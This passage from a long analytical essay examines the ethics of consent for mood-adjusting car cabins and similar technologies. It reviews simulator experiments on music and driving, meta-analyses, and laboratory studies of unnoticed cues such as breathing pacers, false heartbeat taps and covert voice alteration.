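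People must be able to withdraw consent, but a system that keeps a driver contented might also make her less inclined to question it. Her satisfaction while it is running is therefore weaker evidence that she wants it than her satisfaction with a thermostat would be. The car could occasionally switch the feature off for a few days and then ask her whether she wants it back.

Standing consent can meet these requirements even if the car does not announce each adjustment. Douglas's 2024 paper describes a patient who, while fully competent, agrees that a doctor may restrain and sedate him if he becomes delirious. The doctor need not ask again at the bedside, when the patient could not give a sensible answer. An angry driver is far more capable than a delirious patient, but she can similarly decide in advance, while calm, what the car should do when she is agitated.

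The patient, however, agreed to a particular response to a particular condition, while a driver who ticks a box may be agreeing to thousands of adjustments over several years. Software updates could also add new sensors or aims in that time. The driver's permission should therefore cover a stated set of signals, cues and target moods, and the carmaker should ask again before going beyond them.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing political authority, notes that people can consent through a single act or a continuing series of acts. A driver who keeps using the feature might be renewing her consent every day, but only if she remembers that it is on. A small dashboard light and an occasional reminder would help. The car need not announce each change, as long as she can easily find out about it.

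### When other people share the air and sound

Standing consent covers only the person who gave it, but sound, light and scent reach everyone nearby. The four main ways to account for other people are to keep the system off until they agree (opt-in), leave it on until they object (opt-out), post a notice of what is happening so they can decide whether to stay, or prohibit the practice.

| People affected | Opt-in | Opt-out | Posted notice | Prohibition |
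|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult passengers in a private car | Easy to arrange at the start of a trip | A guest may not like to object | A short message or a word from the driver is often enough | Excessive for calming music |
| Children in the car | Needs a parent's permission and, where possible, the child's agreement | A child may not know how to object | Of little use to young children | Reasonable if the target serves somebody else |
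| Shoppers | Possible for cameras, but not for shared music or scent | Possible for cameras, though shoppers must know about them | Useful if people read it and can shop elsewhere | Strongest for covert mood sensing aimed at spending |
| Taxi passengers | Easy to arrange at booking | Passengers must know about the system before they get in | Too late if it first appears during the ride | Strong for cues meant to raise trust regardless of safety |
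| Employees | Unreliable if the employer can penalise refusal | Refusing singles a worker out | Informs people who may be unable to leave | Strong for sensing individual workers' moods |
| Drivers in an emergency | Works if they agreed in advance | Defensible for brief safety measures | No help once the emergency has begun | Could remove a useful protection |

The owner of a car that adjusts its occupants' mood can't consent for an adult passenger, because only the passenger can waive her own rights. Demanding a signed form for slower music would be absurd, since passengers already accept the driver's choice of radio station. But they wouldn't expect a camera to read their faces. The simplest arrangement is for the car to monitor only the driver, tell passengers that the feature is on, and turn it off if anyone objects.

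Children need more protection because they may not understand what they are agreeing to. According to *Evaluating interventions for informed consent for surgery (ICONS)*, decisions about a child's surgery generally require both the parents' permission and the child's assent, meaning that the child goes along with the decision. Both requirements would also suit a car that adjusts a child's mood. Even then, a parent may want quiet when the child has a good reason to cry, such as carsickness, and soothing the child into silence would mainly serve the adults. Liu and colleagues worry that such systems will "correct" the legitimate emotions of children and older people, who often have less power over their care.

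Shoppers can't opt out of shared air and sound. If a shop needed everyone's permission to play music, one customer could silence it for the rest. If it needed only a majority's, the minority would still have to listen. *Muzak. Like the air, only sweeter* recounts a dispute over Muzak in streetcars, in which a court sided with the company and noted that only 3% of people surveyed found the music objectionable. That figure is a reasonable argument that the music did little harm, but it doesn't show that the 3% had consented. In 1969 the International Music Council of UNESCO condemned recorded music in public and private places as an infringement of "the right of everyone to silence".

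A notice at the door is a sensible compromise for ordinary music and scent, provided that customers can go elsewhere. Customers of the only pharmacy in town have little choice, so the pharmacy should keep its music and scent mild or set aside quiet, unscented hours. Using the cameras to estimate moods requires more than a notice. The shop could ask customers who use its app for permission and ignore everyone else's faces. That would probably make the software less useful for increasing spending, but customers have no duty to help the shop sell more.

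Taxi passengers are easier to ask, because the operator could offer a choice at booking between a relaxing cabin and a plain one at the same price. The operator should ask before the ride because a passenger who dislikes the scent can't get out while the taxi is moving.

Employees often have even less choice. Customers may spend twenty minutes in the selling shop, but its staff hear the same music all day, and a sign at the door doesn't help someone who needs the job. The prison paper opens with an employer who makes staff wear electrodes that deliver a motivating current as they work, and Douglas expects most people to object. Software that brightens the lights whenever workers tire has the same aim, though its method is gentler.

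Liu and colleagues cite research suggesting that emotion recognition at work can create extra emotional labour, because workers try to show the feelings that the organisation expects. Choosing better lighting with the staff raises few problems, but consent is a weak justification for sensing individual workers' moods to raise output when the person asking for it also controls their pay.

The case for acting without asking is strongest in an emergency. A driver who is falling asleep or shaking with rage may not answer a question sensibly, and the question could distract her. Ligthart notes that the law can permit medically necessary treatment without consent. Similarly, a car could take brief, proportionate steps to protect someone who had borrowed it and never seen the settings menu, and tell her afterwards.

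This argument applies to fewer cases than it might seem to. If the danger is immediate, a loud warning or automatic braking is likely to help more than a slower song, and neither needs to be hidden. If there is time for music to work gradually, there was usually time to get the driver's consent before setting off. A carmaker that treated every irritable commute as an emergency would never have to seek consent.

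## Driving simulator experiments on music and arousal

A car that calms its driver is easier to defend as a safety feature if calmer drivers drive more safely. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, in which volunteers steer through a scene on a screen while researchers change the music and record their speed, following distance and mistakes. Unlike cabins that respond to the driver's body, these experiments did not adjust the music to how the driver felt. But they do test the assumptions behind such cabins, that music changes a driver's state and that this state changes how she drives.

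### Arousal and attention

One explanation of how music affects driving is that it changes arousal, and that performance plotted against arousal forms an upside-down U, with its peak at a moderate level. Lively music should therefore help a drowsy driver, whose arousal is too low, and calm music should help an enraged one, whose arousal is too high.

A simple version of the curve is

$$P = P_{\max} - k\,(A - A^*)^2,$$

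where $P$ is performance, $A$ is arousal, $A^*$ is the best level and $k$ sets how quickly performance falls away from it. Suppose the best level is 5 on a nine-point scale and a song lowers arousal by one point. A driver who starts at 8 moves from three points above the best level to two, and her loss of performance shrinks from $9k$ to $4k$. A driver who starts at 5 gets slightly worse, by $k$. Experiments on relaxed volunteers could therefore find almost nothing even if the same song would help someone who was furious.

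This also makes the theory hard to refute. If music improves driving, a researcher can say the drivers began with too little arousal, and if it makes no difference, the researcher can say they were already near the peak. A proper test would measure each driver's arousal first and predict whether music would improve or worsen their driving.

The other explanation is that music takes up attention. In *The effects of music tempo on simulated driving performance and vehicular control* (2001), Warren Brodsky of Ben-Gurion University argued that fast music gives the listener more events to process and more changes to hold in memory. Lyrics add to the load because the listener processes them as language. If this explanation is right, music should do the most harm where driving is already demanding, such as at a busy junction.

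Both explanations could be right, but they lead to different predictions about calming music. If music affects driving through arousal, a slow song can help an agitated driver drive better, whereas if it works by taking up attention, a slow song only does less harm than a fast one, and it might be better for the car to turn the music off.

Drivers may also compensate for the attention that music takes up. The psychologist Ray Fuller's Driver Control Theory holds that people adjust their driving, for example by slowing down, to keep its demands within what they think they can handle. Music could then use up a driver's spare attention without any visible effect until something unexpected happened.

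### Does faster music make people drive faster?

Brodsky's experiments are the best-known evidence that music tempo affects driving. In the most often cited one, 20 people drove in a simulator with slow music (40 to 70 beats per minute), medium music (85 to 110) and fast music (above 120). Average speed rose with tempo, from 132 km/h to 136 and then 140, and so did drivers' estimates of their own speed. They ran red lights, crossed lane markings and had collisions most often when the music was fast.

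Even with slow music, the drivers went far above the route's speed limits, which were 50 km/h in town and 105 km/h on the motorway. They had no speedometer, but Brodsky had told them to drive normally and obey the rules. The result may therefore apply mainly to people who are not trying very hard to control their speed. Tempo had no reliable effect on arousal in these experiments, which favours Brodsky's attention explanation.

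In 2018 a team in Lyon reported three experiments with a more constrained task. Drivers spent three minutes following a car that sped up and slowed down between 45 and 95 km/h. The researchers measured the gap between the cars in seconds and how well drivers matched the lead car's changes of speed.

In the first experiment, 24 people drove in silence, with a favourite track, and with the same track sped up or slowed down by 30%. Compared with silence, the unaltered track raised heart rate by 2.7 beats per minute and shortened the gap by 0.63 seconds, or about 12 metres at 70 km/h. Changing the track's tempo had no significant effect on driving. A metronome ticking at the same three tempos changed neither arousal nor driving.

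The second experiment used Brodsky's 12 tracks with 32 drivers. Music at any tempo made them respond sooner when the car in front changed speed. The only significant difference between tempos was that drivers adjusted their speed more fully with slow music than with fast. The experiment differed from Brodsky's in that the music was quieter (70 decibels instead of 85), each tempo lasted three minutes instead of eight, and drivers could see a speedometer.

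For the third experiment, the team asked 70 people to rate 160 hit singles for how arousing and how pleasant they were. Another 32 people then drove while listening to tracks from the extremes of those ratings. Compared with silence, arousing tracks shortened the gap whether they were pleasant or unpleasant, while relaxing tracks did not shorten it significantly. All the music helped drivers match the other car's speed. Drivers listening to arousing music therefore responded better but left less room for error, and the researchers concluded that such music could not count as a safety improvement.

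The pleasant, relaxing tracks left drivers more aroused than silence did. These drivers were not angry to begin with, so the tracks might still calm an angry driver. But a car that starts a slow song in a quiet cabin to calm its driver could make them slightly less calm.

### Changing the tempo or changing the song

Brodsky compared different pieces of music, so his fast and slow conditions could also differ in melody, rhythm, instruments and mood. If people drive faster to a fast dance track than to a slow ballad, any of these differences could be the reason. Changing the tempo of a single track is a better test of tempo because it keeps most of these features the same.

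One problem with that method is that a favourite song played 30% slower may just sound wrong. In the Lyon team's first experiment, people's favourites also varied so much in tempo that the slowest sped-up track (94 beats per minute) was slower than the fastest slowed-down one (100).

In *Impact of Music Tempo on Simulated Driving Performance*, Navarro and Reynaud made a smaller change, speeding up or slowing down drivers' chosen tracks by 10%. The drivers either followed another car or drove freely. Their heart rate and self-reported arousal shifted slightly, but their following distance and speed did not change. A shift in arousal can evidently be too small to affect driving, as the upside-down U would predict for people near its peak.

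To calm someone, a car with software that generates music could gradually slow down whatever is playing, while one that picks from a library could switch to another song. The experiments support switching. In the Lyon ratings, a track's measured tempo correlated with how arousing people found it at r = 0.48. Tempo therefore accounted for less than a quarter of the variation, so a system that chose music by tempo alone would often choose badly.

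### Calming music in city traffic

A group led by Costas Karageorghis at Brunel University London ran three simulator studies under conditions closer to those of the calming car. In *Interactive effects of task load and music tempo* (Karageorghis, Kuan and colleagues, 2022), 46 people drove through a busy city and along a quiet motorway for eight minutes at a time. Each drive had fast music (130 to 140 beats per minute), slow music (60 to 70) or none. In the city, they also had to repeat a traffic announcement aloud to increase the task load.

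In *Psychological, psychophysiological and behavioural effects of participant-selected vs. researcher-selected music*, Karageorghis, Mouchlianitis and colleagues (2021) tested 27 young men in simulated city traffic. The men drove with fast and slow tracks they had picked from lists based on their favourite radio stations, with moderately paced music the researchers had chosen, and with recorded traffic noise without music.

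The table gives average self-reported arousal on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Drive | Fast music | Slow music | Without music |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, 46 drivers | 5.70 | 3.85 | 5.24 |
| Motorway, the same 46 drivers | 4.85 | 3.09 | 3.11 |
| City, 27 young men | 6.56 | 4.22 | 6.00 (traffic noise) |

In the city, drivers reported much lower arousal with slow music than with fast music, and lower arousal than with no music. On the quiet motorway, slow music made almost no difference, perhaps because drivers had little stress to relieve. The 46 drivers also felt considerably better with music at either tempo than without it.

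Their driving changed much less. Karageorghis and colleagues had expected fast music to make drivers take more risks in the city, but rejected that hypothesis. The researchers rated how riskily people handled four events, and fast music stood out only at a traffic light. At a pedestrian crossing, drivers got worse risk ratings with music of either tempo than without it, which fits the attention explanation, although they drove faster there without music. Music made no significant difference when a rubbish lorry blocked the way or a car cut in. The researchers still advise drivers to be careful with fast music in cities, which is sensible enough but goes beyond what these results support.

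The young men used the brake less with their own slow music, but they barely touched it in any condition. Their average speed was 38.3 km/h with slow music and 38.5 km/h with fast music, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their risk ratings did not differ overall either. Introverts drove more slowly with slow music, while extroverts drove more slowly with fast music. With 11 introverts and 16 extroverts, the sample is too small to justify building personality tests into cars, but the result merits a larger study.

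The comparison with traffic noise also favours the music, because the researchers played the noise as loudly as the songs, at 70 decibels, and the men found it unpleasant. Some of the apparent calming effect may have come from removing the noise, which good car insulation can do without software.

The group's third study, *Psychological and psychophysiological effects of music intensity and lyrics* (Karageorghis, Kuan and colleagues, 2021), varied lyrics and loudness instead of tempo. In it, 34 young drivers heard the same music with and without lyrics, at 60 and at 75 decibels. They reported less arousal with soft instrumental music (3.29) than with loud music with lyrics (5.12). Speed, heart measurements and risk ratings did not change. The paper also cites work by FakhrHosseini and Jeon in which music soothed anger and led to safer driving, which is closer to the calming car's purpose.

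Earlier, Marjolein van der Zwaag and colleagues had tested music that each driver had chosen to match a positive or negative mood. In *The influence of music on mood and performance while driving* (2012), they reported that the music maintained drivers' moods during a simulated drive and that people breathed more slowly with music than without it, though their heart rate didn't change. Drivers swerved more in narrower lanes, but music did not worsen their driving there. According to Karageorghis and colleagues, van der Zwaag's group also found that an abrupt switch from stimulating to calming music made drivers calmer and improved their driving. The calming car would make a similar switch if its driver were already playing lively music.

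Brodsky went on to develop music for safer driving with Micha Kizner. Their easy-listening pieces had restrained rhythms and no memorable tunes, so that there was little to distract a driver. Brodsky and Zack Slor then studied young novices in *Background music as a risk factor for distraction among young-novice drivers*. According to Karageorghis and colleagues, the drivers made more miscalculations and committed more violations with their own music than with the music designed for safety.

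Other evidence suggests that drivers do better with music they choose themselves. In *Music can affect your driving*, an overview, Haghani (2025) reports that self-chosen music tends to distract drivers less, and that several experiments found more collisions and violations when researchers imposed the music. But *The Effect of Music Familiarity on Driving*, a simulator study, found that who chose the music made no difference to performance. These results may differ because music chosen by someone else can be a bland piece written for the purpose or a song the driver can't stand. A car that chooses music for its driver could play either kind.

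### Tired drivers

Slow music could be the wrong choice for a tired driver. Li, Chen and Zhang (2019), in *Effect of Music Tempo on Long-Distance Driving*, tested this on a real motorway in China, where 16 people each made four drives. On each drive, they spent 80 minutes without music to become tired, then drove for another hour with slow, medium or fast music, or in silence. The researchers estimated fatigue from brain activity and eye movements.

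For the first 30 minutes, music at any tempo reduced the signs of fatigue. After that, drivers with slow music looked more tired than drivers in silence. Fast music still held off fatigue, but Li and colleagues found that it impaired attention, so they recommended a medium tempo for long drives.

The three versions came from different performers, so they differed in more than tempo. Each lasted about five minutes and played on repeat, so drivers heard the same piece around 12 times in an hour. They could have grown tired of it, and a real playlist might help for longer. Still, Haghani's overview also reports that the boost to alertness fades after about 15 to 25 minutes.

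Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-phase effects of emotional music on driving fatigue*, kept tempo at about 110 beats per minute and varied the emotion of the songs. Twelve people each made five one-hour simulated drives. Changes in pupil size suggested that happy music delayed fatigue during the first 40 minutes compared with driving noise alone, whereas sad music made no significant difference. But people reported feeling tired after almost all the drives, including those with happy music. The study measured fatigue with eye data and questionnaires, so its fatigue results do not show whether anyone drove better.

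A car therefore has to stop calming its driver at some point. If slow music has calmed an angry driver who still has two hours of motorway ahead, the same playlist may start to make her drowsy. A car that aims for medium arousal would have to detect this change, and it could not if it treated every low arousal reading as a success.

### Pooling the experiments

Researchers have combined the many small experiments in meta-analyses, which average results across studies. Millet, Ahn and Chattah, in *The impact of music on vehicular performance* (2019), examined 118 publications and found 12 that met their criteria. Overall, people who listened to music had more collisions and controlled their speed and following distance less well. Tempo made no significant difference. Soft music was also associated with worse driving, so turning the volume down may not remove the risk.

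Ghojazadeh, Farhoudi and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of music on driving performance and physiological and psychological indicators*, reviewed 19 studies with 987 participants and reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that music had adverse effects on some measures but thought it improved safety on many others.

The results of the meta-analysis don't support much confidence either way. It reports that loud and medium-volume music increases speed, but the standardised differences are d = 0.01 and d = 0.02, and both confidence intervals include zero, so there is no detectable effect. Quiet music appeared to slow drivers considerably (d = −1.17), but the whole analysis of speed rests on four studies. The pooled effect on arousal was 0.07, with an interval from −1.57 to 1.71, which includes both a very large decrease and a very large increase.

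The result for reaction time is even less plausible. A pooled effect of d = −3.27 would mean that a typical driver with music reacts faster than more than 99.9% of drivers without it. The estimate comes from three studies whose results differed greatly, and the researchers' own checks suggested a high probability of publication bias, which arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. When a study had not separated its results by volume or tempo, the researchers also entered the same values under each possible category, so some results may have been counted more than once.

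The newest experiment is largely inconclusive. Payre, Alatrash and Karageorghis (2026), in *Back Behind The Wheel*, had 35 visitors to a British motor museum drive a simulator for three minutes each with a Taylor Swift song at 85 beats per minute, a song by Rosé and Bruno Mars at 149, and traffic noise. The music made no difference to people's reported feelings and had no consistent effect on how demanding they found the drive. The researchers suggested that the drives may have been too short and too much fun, and that being watched by other visitors may have affected the drivers. They reported questionnaire answers but not measured speeds or collisions.

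These experiments provide much stronger evidence that music changes how drivers say they feel than that it changes how they drive. The carmaker could reasonably offer the calming car's music as a comfort feature. If it asked drivers to consent because the music prevents accidents, it would need evidence that these studies do not provide.

### What 3 km/h can do

A small effect on speed would still be worth knowing about, because braking distance rises with the square of speed. If $v$ is speed, $\mu$ the grip between tyres and road, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, the distance a car needs to brake to a stop is

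$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

If music raises a driver's speed from 50 to 53 km/h and grip stays the same, her braking distance grows by a factor of $(53/50)^2 \approx 1.12$. A 6% increase in speed therefore lengthens the braking distance by about 12%.

On a dry road with $\mu = 0.7$, increasing her speed from 50 to 53 km/h lengthens her braking distance from about 14.0 metres to 15.8. If she takes a second to react, she also travels 14.7 metres before she brakes, instead of 13.9. If a child were standing exactly where the car would have stopped from 50 km/h, the car braking from 53 km/h would still be moving at about 21 km/h when it reached the child.

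The example uses the same proportional increase in speed that Brodsky found between slow and fast music, from 132 to 140 km/h. If we use the speeds of the 27 young men in city traffic instead, the difference between slow and fast music would change braking distance by only about 1%. Higher speed certainly lengthens braking distance, but it is not certain that music raises speed by 3 km/h in ordinary driving.

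### From the simulator to the road

Simulators let researchers repeat the same drive with different music and have a pedestrian appear at the same point each time. But people may drive more recklessly than on a real road because nobody can get hurt. This may be why Brodsky's drivers averaged more than 130 km/h.

Simulators can also make people more careful. The 34 drivers in the lyrics study knew that researchers were watching them and had been told to keep to 30 mph (about 48 km/h). Karageorghis and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why louder music did not make the drivers speed up, and that they might behave differently on a real road. The speed instruction also makes the study a poor test of whether music changes how fast people choose to drive.

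A simulator also cannot measure how often music causes real crashes. Researchers count simulated collisions, running red lights and close following as plausible signs of crash risk, but a shorter gap matters only if the car in front brakes hard, which it usually doesn't. An eight-minute drive is also weak evidence about the effects of a habit that lasts for years. Many volunteers were students or other young adults, while buyers of expensive cars with mood sensors are probably older.

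Researchers can't run the more dangerous experiments on public roads. The Harvard Gazette's *You heard it first and then died* (2026) explains that it would be unethical to tell half the drivers in a study to search for music in traffic. In *Smartphones, Online Music Streaming, and Traffic Fatalities*, Patel, Worsham and colleagues (2026) instead studied the release days of the 10 albums with the most first-day streams between 2017 and 2022. They compared US road deaths on those days with deaths on the 10 days before and after each release.

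Streaming rose by nearly 40% on release days. The Autopian's *Researchers have found that fatal crashes spike* quotes figures of about 139 deaths on a release day, compared with 121 on the surrounding days. The increase was 18 deaths (confidence interval about 5 to 32), or 15%.

Patel and colleagues think the likely cause is drivers using their phones. Their study therefore provides little evidence about arousal or tempo, and it doesn't show that listening to a new album is dangerous if somebody else puts it on. If anything, it slightly supports letting the car choose the music, because the driver would have less reason to pick up her phone.

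Even the explanation about phones is in dispute. Gaurav Sood reanalysed the data and extended them to later albums, in work quoted in the blog post *Did Taylor Swift kill a bunch of people?* (2026). Sood agreed that deaths were higher on release days but found that they did not rise with the number of streams. Taylor Swift's *The Tortured Poets Department* had 313 million streams, and there were about two fewer deaths than expected on its release day. *Her Loss*, by Drake and 21 Savage, had 97 million streams, and there were 63 more deaths than expected. A few albums can't rule out a link, because daily deaths vary a lot for other reasons, but if streaming is the cause, more streaming ought to mean more deaths.

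### What drivers noticed

The drivers in these experiments could hear the music, but it is less clear whether they noticed its effect on them. After the three Brunel studies, the researchers asked all 107 drivers about music and driving. Karageorghis, Payre and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers in *Influence of music on driver psychology and safety-relevant behaviours*. Before the study, 76% had used music to influence their mood while driving in a city, and another 12% had done so occasionally or in some conditions. Of those who answered the next question, 71% said that music had changed how they experienced the simulated drive.

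Many people knowingly use music to change how they feel. Respondents were less sure about its effect on their driving. When asked whether listening to music would make them drive more safely in future, 47% said yes, 25% said no, and the rest said sometimes or that it depended. Some said music kept them alert, while others said they could get carried away by it or might miss a hazard.

The same three studies had found little effect on speed or risk-taking, so the 47% were more optimistic than the results of their own drives justified. Feeling calmer could easily make people believe they are driving better. Participants also gave their answers after an experiment that was obviously about music, so the answers do not show what people would notice on an ordinary journey.

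Drivers might at least notice a change in speed. Li, Parizet and Colangeli (2026), in *The Influence of Interior Noise on Just-Noticeable Speed Differences*, showed 30 people pairs of short driving videos and asked which car was going faster. At around 40 km/h, the smallest difference they could reliably detect averaged about 1.2 km/h with the sound of an engine or electric motor, and 2.7 km/h in silence. These averages exclude 10 people whose results at that speed were too unstable to use. An increase of 3 km/h would be just large enough to notice by this measure.

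But those viewers had nothing else to do, and they saw the two speeds one after the other. A driver whose speed rises gradually over several minutes has no such comparison, and music may cover some of the engine noise that would have helped her judge her speed. Brodsky's drivers estimated their speed as higher when the music was faster, so they had some sense of going faster, yet they did not slow down.

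The driver of a calming car could see from the speedometer that she was doing 53 km/h, but not that the music had affected her speed. She can judge whether the car makes her feel calmer, but to find out whether it makes her a safer driver, she would need records of many drives with the feature on and off, which the carmaker could collect much more easily.

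## Laboratory experiments on cues that people do not notice

The drivers in the simulators could hear the music and had good reason to think the experiment was about it. Other researchers have used fainter cues, or hidden a cue's purpose, while people worked at a computer, read aloud or waited for a buzzer. If such cues can change how people feel without their knowing, a taxi passenger's silence about the scent is poor evidence that she accepts it.

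### Designing for inattention

In *Mindless computing*, Adams, Costa and colleagues (2015) proposed technology that changes behaviour without needing the user's conscious awareness. A project description by Costa, also called *Mindless Computing*, gives two examples. One is a plate that uses an illusion to change how large a portion seems. The other is a phone app that influences how people speak by altering the pitch of their voice and playing it back through headphones while they talk.

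The case for cues that people do not notice starts from the weaknesses of techniques that need attention and effort. Adams and colleagues found that 94% of behaviour-change technologies relied on people reflecting on information about themselves, such as a log of what they had eaten. People tire of this, and many return to their old habits once they stop keeping track. Deliberate techniques also compete with whatever else a person is doing. An office worker may have to stop working to do a breathing exercise, and someone in the middle of a row has little effort to spare for one. Costa, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Regulating Feelings During Interpersonal Conflicts by Changing Voice Self-perception*, add that many ways of managing emotion take conscious effort, which often limits how well they work in practice.

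These are good reasons to build cues that need little attention, but they don't justify secrecy. A technology that works without people's awareness may still work when they know about it. Many optical illusions persist after people learn the trick, so someone could buy the plate knowing what it does. A cue that stops working once people know about it is much harder to reconcile with informed consent. Critics also object to the loss of reflection. *Reflective Computing* (Akhtar, 2026), a review of 134 interactive systems, scored persuasive technology among the lowest for supporting reflection.

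### Slowing people's breathing

Breathing is a convenient target because it is usually automatic but people can also control it. Stress tends to speed it up, and deliberately slowing it can make people calmer. A designer might therefore present a slow rhythm in the background and hope that people's breathing slows towards that pace.

In *BrightBeat*, Ghandeharioun and Picard (2017) used sounds and images on ordinary computers to try to slow users' breathing. Sound or screen brightness rose and fell in imitation of the user's own breathing, but more slowly. In a randomised trial with a placebo condition, BrightBeat slowed the breathing of 32 people doing work tasks and improved their self-reported calmness and focus. They also strongly preferred it for future use. Ghandeharioun's thesis, *BrightBeat* (2016), covers a series of studies with 54 people and includes a version that users could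 feel.

The rhythm was so subtle that MIT Media Lab's *BrightBeat* page uses an exaggerated animation to show it. But people can notice a cue even if it doesn't need their attention. Those who said they would like to use BrightBeat again presumably knew by then what they were being asked about. The trial is better evidence that people can benefit from a rhythm while working than that they can be unaware of it. The method later failed with drivers.

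Leslie, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Engineering Music to Slow Breathing and Invite Relaxed Physiology*, did more to hide the purpose. They told 19 people that the music was there to relieve boredom during a repetitive task. Participants heard a warning sound, waited 4.5 seconds and pressed a key as soon as a buzzer went off. After a block of about seven minutes in silence, they did three more with ambient music whose loudness swelled and faded by 6 decibels, like slow breaths. The researchers tried three versions in random order:

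- The fixed version swelled six times a minute for everyone.
- The personal-tempo version swelled at 75% of the listener's own breathing rate, measured at the start, up to a limit of 15 times a minute.
- The live version followed the listener's breathing from moment to moment.

The personal tempo would be 12 for a person who breathes 16 times a minute and 9 for someone who breathes 12 times a minute. Adjusting the tempo to the person makes sense because, as *Toward Breathing Edges* (2020) notes, adults' resting rates range from about 12 to 20 breaths a minute, and a rate that is already low is harder to reduce.

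People breathed more slowly with all three versions than in silence, and the personal tempo had the largest effect. It was also the only version that significantly affected skin conductance, a sign of arousal. Heart rate did not differ significantly across the four blocks overall. The live version came closest to a closed loop, but it was less effective than the personal tempo, which was based on a single measurement of each person's breathing. This may be because music that copies someone's breathing doesn't give them a slower rhythm to follow.

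The silent block always came first, which weakens the result, because people may have settled down as the session went on, whatever the music. They had also walked up and down three flights of stairs before the researchers fitted the EEG caps, though the fitting probably gave them time to recover. Leslie and colleagues compared each kind of music with silence but not with the other kinds, so they would need a direct comparison to support their claim that personalising the music made it significantly more effective.

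PsyPost's *How the pace of your breath alters the way you see faces* (2026) notes that people often change their breathing without realising it when they concentrate on a demanding laboratory task. The experiment it reports avoided this problem by having 31 adults deliberately match their breathing to cues on a screen, so it provides little evidence about unnoticed influence.

### When slower breathing brings no calm

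Two of the researchers behind mindless computing, Alexander Adams and Tanzeem Choudhury, later worked on a laptop attachment that blows gentle pulses of air towards the user's nose. In *BreathePulse*, Gemicioglu, Viranda and colleagues (2024) taught people to inhale when they felt the air and exhale when it stopped. The pulses came at 75% of each person's normal breathing rate. Participants then did an easy and a hard memory task with pulsing air, constant air and no air. The researchers analysed data from 23 participants.

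The fan's pulses of air slowed breathing by about 1.9 breaths a minute compared with no air, while constant air did not slow it. The difference was clear in the easy task but not in the hard one. People who said they had paid more attention to the fan spent 37 percentage points more of their time breathing slowly. The pulses also raised people's workload ratings by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. They made no significant difference to anxiety, mood or heart-rate variability. One participant found the air "very soothing", but another found its stopping and starting stressful.

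These people knew what the air was for and were trying to follow it, so the experiment did not repeat BrightBeat. It does show that slower breathing and feeling calmer do not always occur together. *Challenges in evaluating technological interventions for affect regulation* raises the same difficulty, in a study where people received a vibrating breathing pacer during a stressful mental task. Breathing, anxiety and skin conductance all changed, but the researchers could not show that the change in breathing had caused the other two.

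A car that slowed its driver's breathing could therefore record a success while she felt no better. She might even feel worse if following the rhythm took effort she needed for driving.

### False signals from one's own body

Some devices work by misleading people about their own bodies. EmotionCheck, a watch-like device that Costa helped to develop at Cornell University, taps the wearer's wrist slightly slower than her heartbeat. Costa explains in the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Cornell researchers create mental health personal aid* that wearers who aren't really thinking about the taps get the impression that they are feeling their own pulse.

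In a 2016 experiment with 67 people, Costa and colleagues reported that taps imitating a slow heartbeat, presented as the person's own, kept anxiety lower than in the control group and the other conditions. Another team later used puffs of air at the wrist instead of taps, and reported that anxiety stayed low during a maths challenge. The agreement is encouraging, but someone who believes her heart is beating slowly has an obvious reason to report that she is calm, and it is hard to tell from a questionnaire whether she feels calm or has only concluded that she must be.

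A hidden version of EmotionCheck is easier to call manipulation than slow music is, because the wearer feels the taps but wrongly believes that they track her own heartbeat. A buyer who knows how the device works could still agree to it in advance and forget about it while anxious, although it might not work as well for her.

*Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states* (Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested a hidden cue. People read a story aloud while hearing their own voices through headphones, and software gradually made the voices sound happier, sadder or more afraid. Science Friday's *The Emotive Power of Voice* reports that the processing took about 20 milliseconds, compared with the 1 or 2 milliseconds in which people normally hear themselves. Sixteen people, about 14%, noticed the change, and the researchers left them out of the main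 results. The others' moods shifted towards the emotion in the altered voice, according to both self-reports and skin conductance.

Aucouturier and colleagues explain this with self-perception theory, which holds that people work out what they feel partly by observing themselves, as they would observe someone else. A woman who hears herself sounding cheerful may conclude that she is fairly cheerful.

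Costa and colleagues applied the idea to conflict in a 2018 paper. People who heard their own voices in a calmer tone during an argument with a partner felt less anxious. In a second experiment, people who heard their own voices at a lower pitch during a debate felt more powerful. Lund University's *Way you sound affects your mood* suggests altering the emotional atmosphere of online meetings. *DAVID*, a paper on the open-source voice software, proposes experiments on whether a happier-sounding voice changes people's decisions, which would bring the method closer to persuasion.

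### What happened when speakers noticed

Members of the 2016 team ran a follow-up in which they expected more people to notice the change to their voice. In *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed*, Goupil, Johansson and colleagues (2021) asked 48 people to read 36 emotional scenarios aloud and describe how they would feel in each. The researchers made the speaker's voice sound happier for a third of the scenarios, sadder for a third, and left it unaltered for the rest. The happy setting raised pitch by half a semitone and imitated the effect of smiling on the voice. The change built up over 2.5 seconds as the speaker began each scenario. The researchers switched condition after every four scenarios, so speakers could compare several versions of their own voice.

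Afterwards, 17 people (35%) showed that they had detected the change. Among the other 31, the happy voice raised ratings of how pleasant the situations would feel by 0.16 of a standard deviation of their ordinary ratings. The sad voice did not significantly lower those ratings, though it made people less confident in their answers. Neither voice significantly changed the pleasantness ratings of the people who had noticed.

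Goupil and colleagues also looked for signs of unconscious detection in the speakers' pitch. People who hear their own voice at the wrong pitch often compensate by shifting their pitch the other way. Of the 31 people who had reported nothing, 13 did this, and two others shifted their pitch in the same direction as the software. Goupil and colleagues counted all 15 as having detected the change without knowing it. The happy voice had no significant effect on those who shifted their pitch in response to it, so the mood effect seems to depend on speakers accepting the altered voice as their own.

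This only partly confirms the 2016 result. Happy voices worked but sad ones mostly didn't, and people were rating imagined situations instead of their current mood. The researchers also didn't choose at random who would notice, so the people who did may have differed in other ways, such as having a better ear for pitch. The result doesn't show that ambient cues stop working once people notice them, because music in a car can calm a driver without her mistaking it for her own voice.

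### How to find out what people noticed

Researchers usually test awareness by asking questions, and the answers can depend on when they ask. Goupil and colleagues' participants spent about 47 minutes on the scenarios before the questions began. A participant who briefly thought her voice sounded odd in the fifth minute could easily have forgotten by then.

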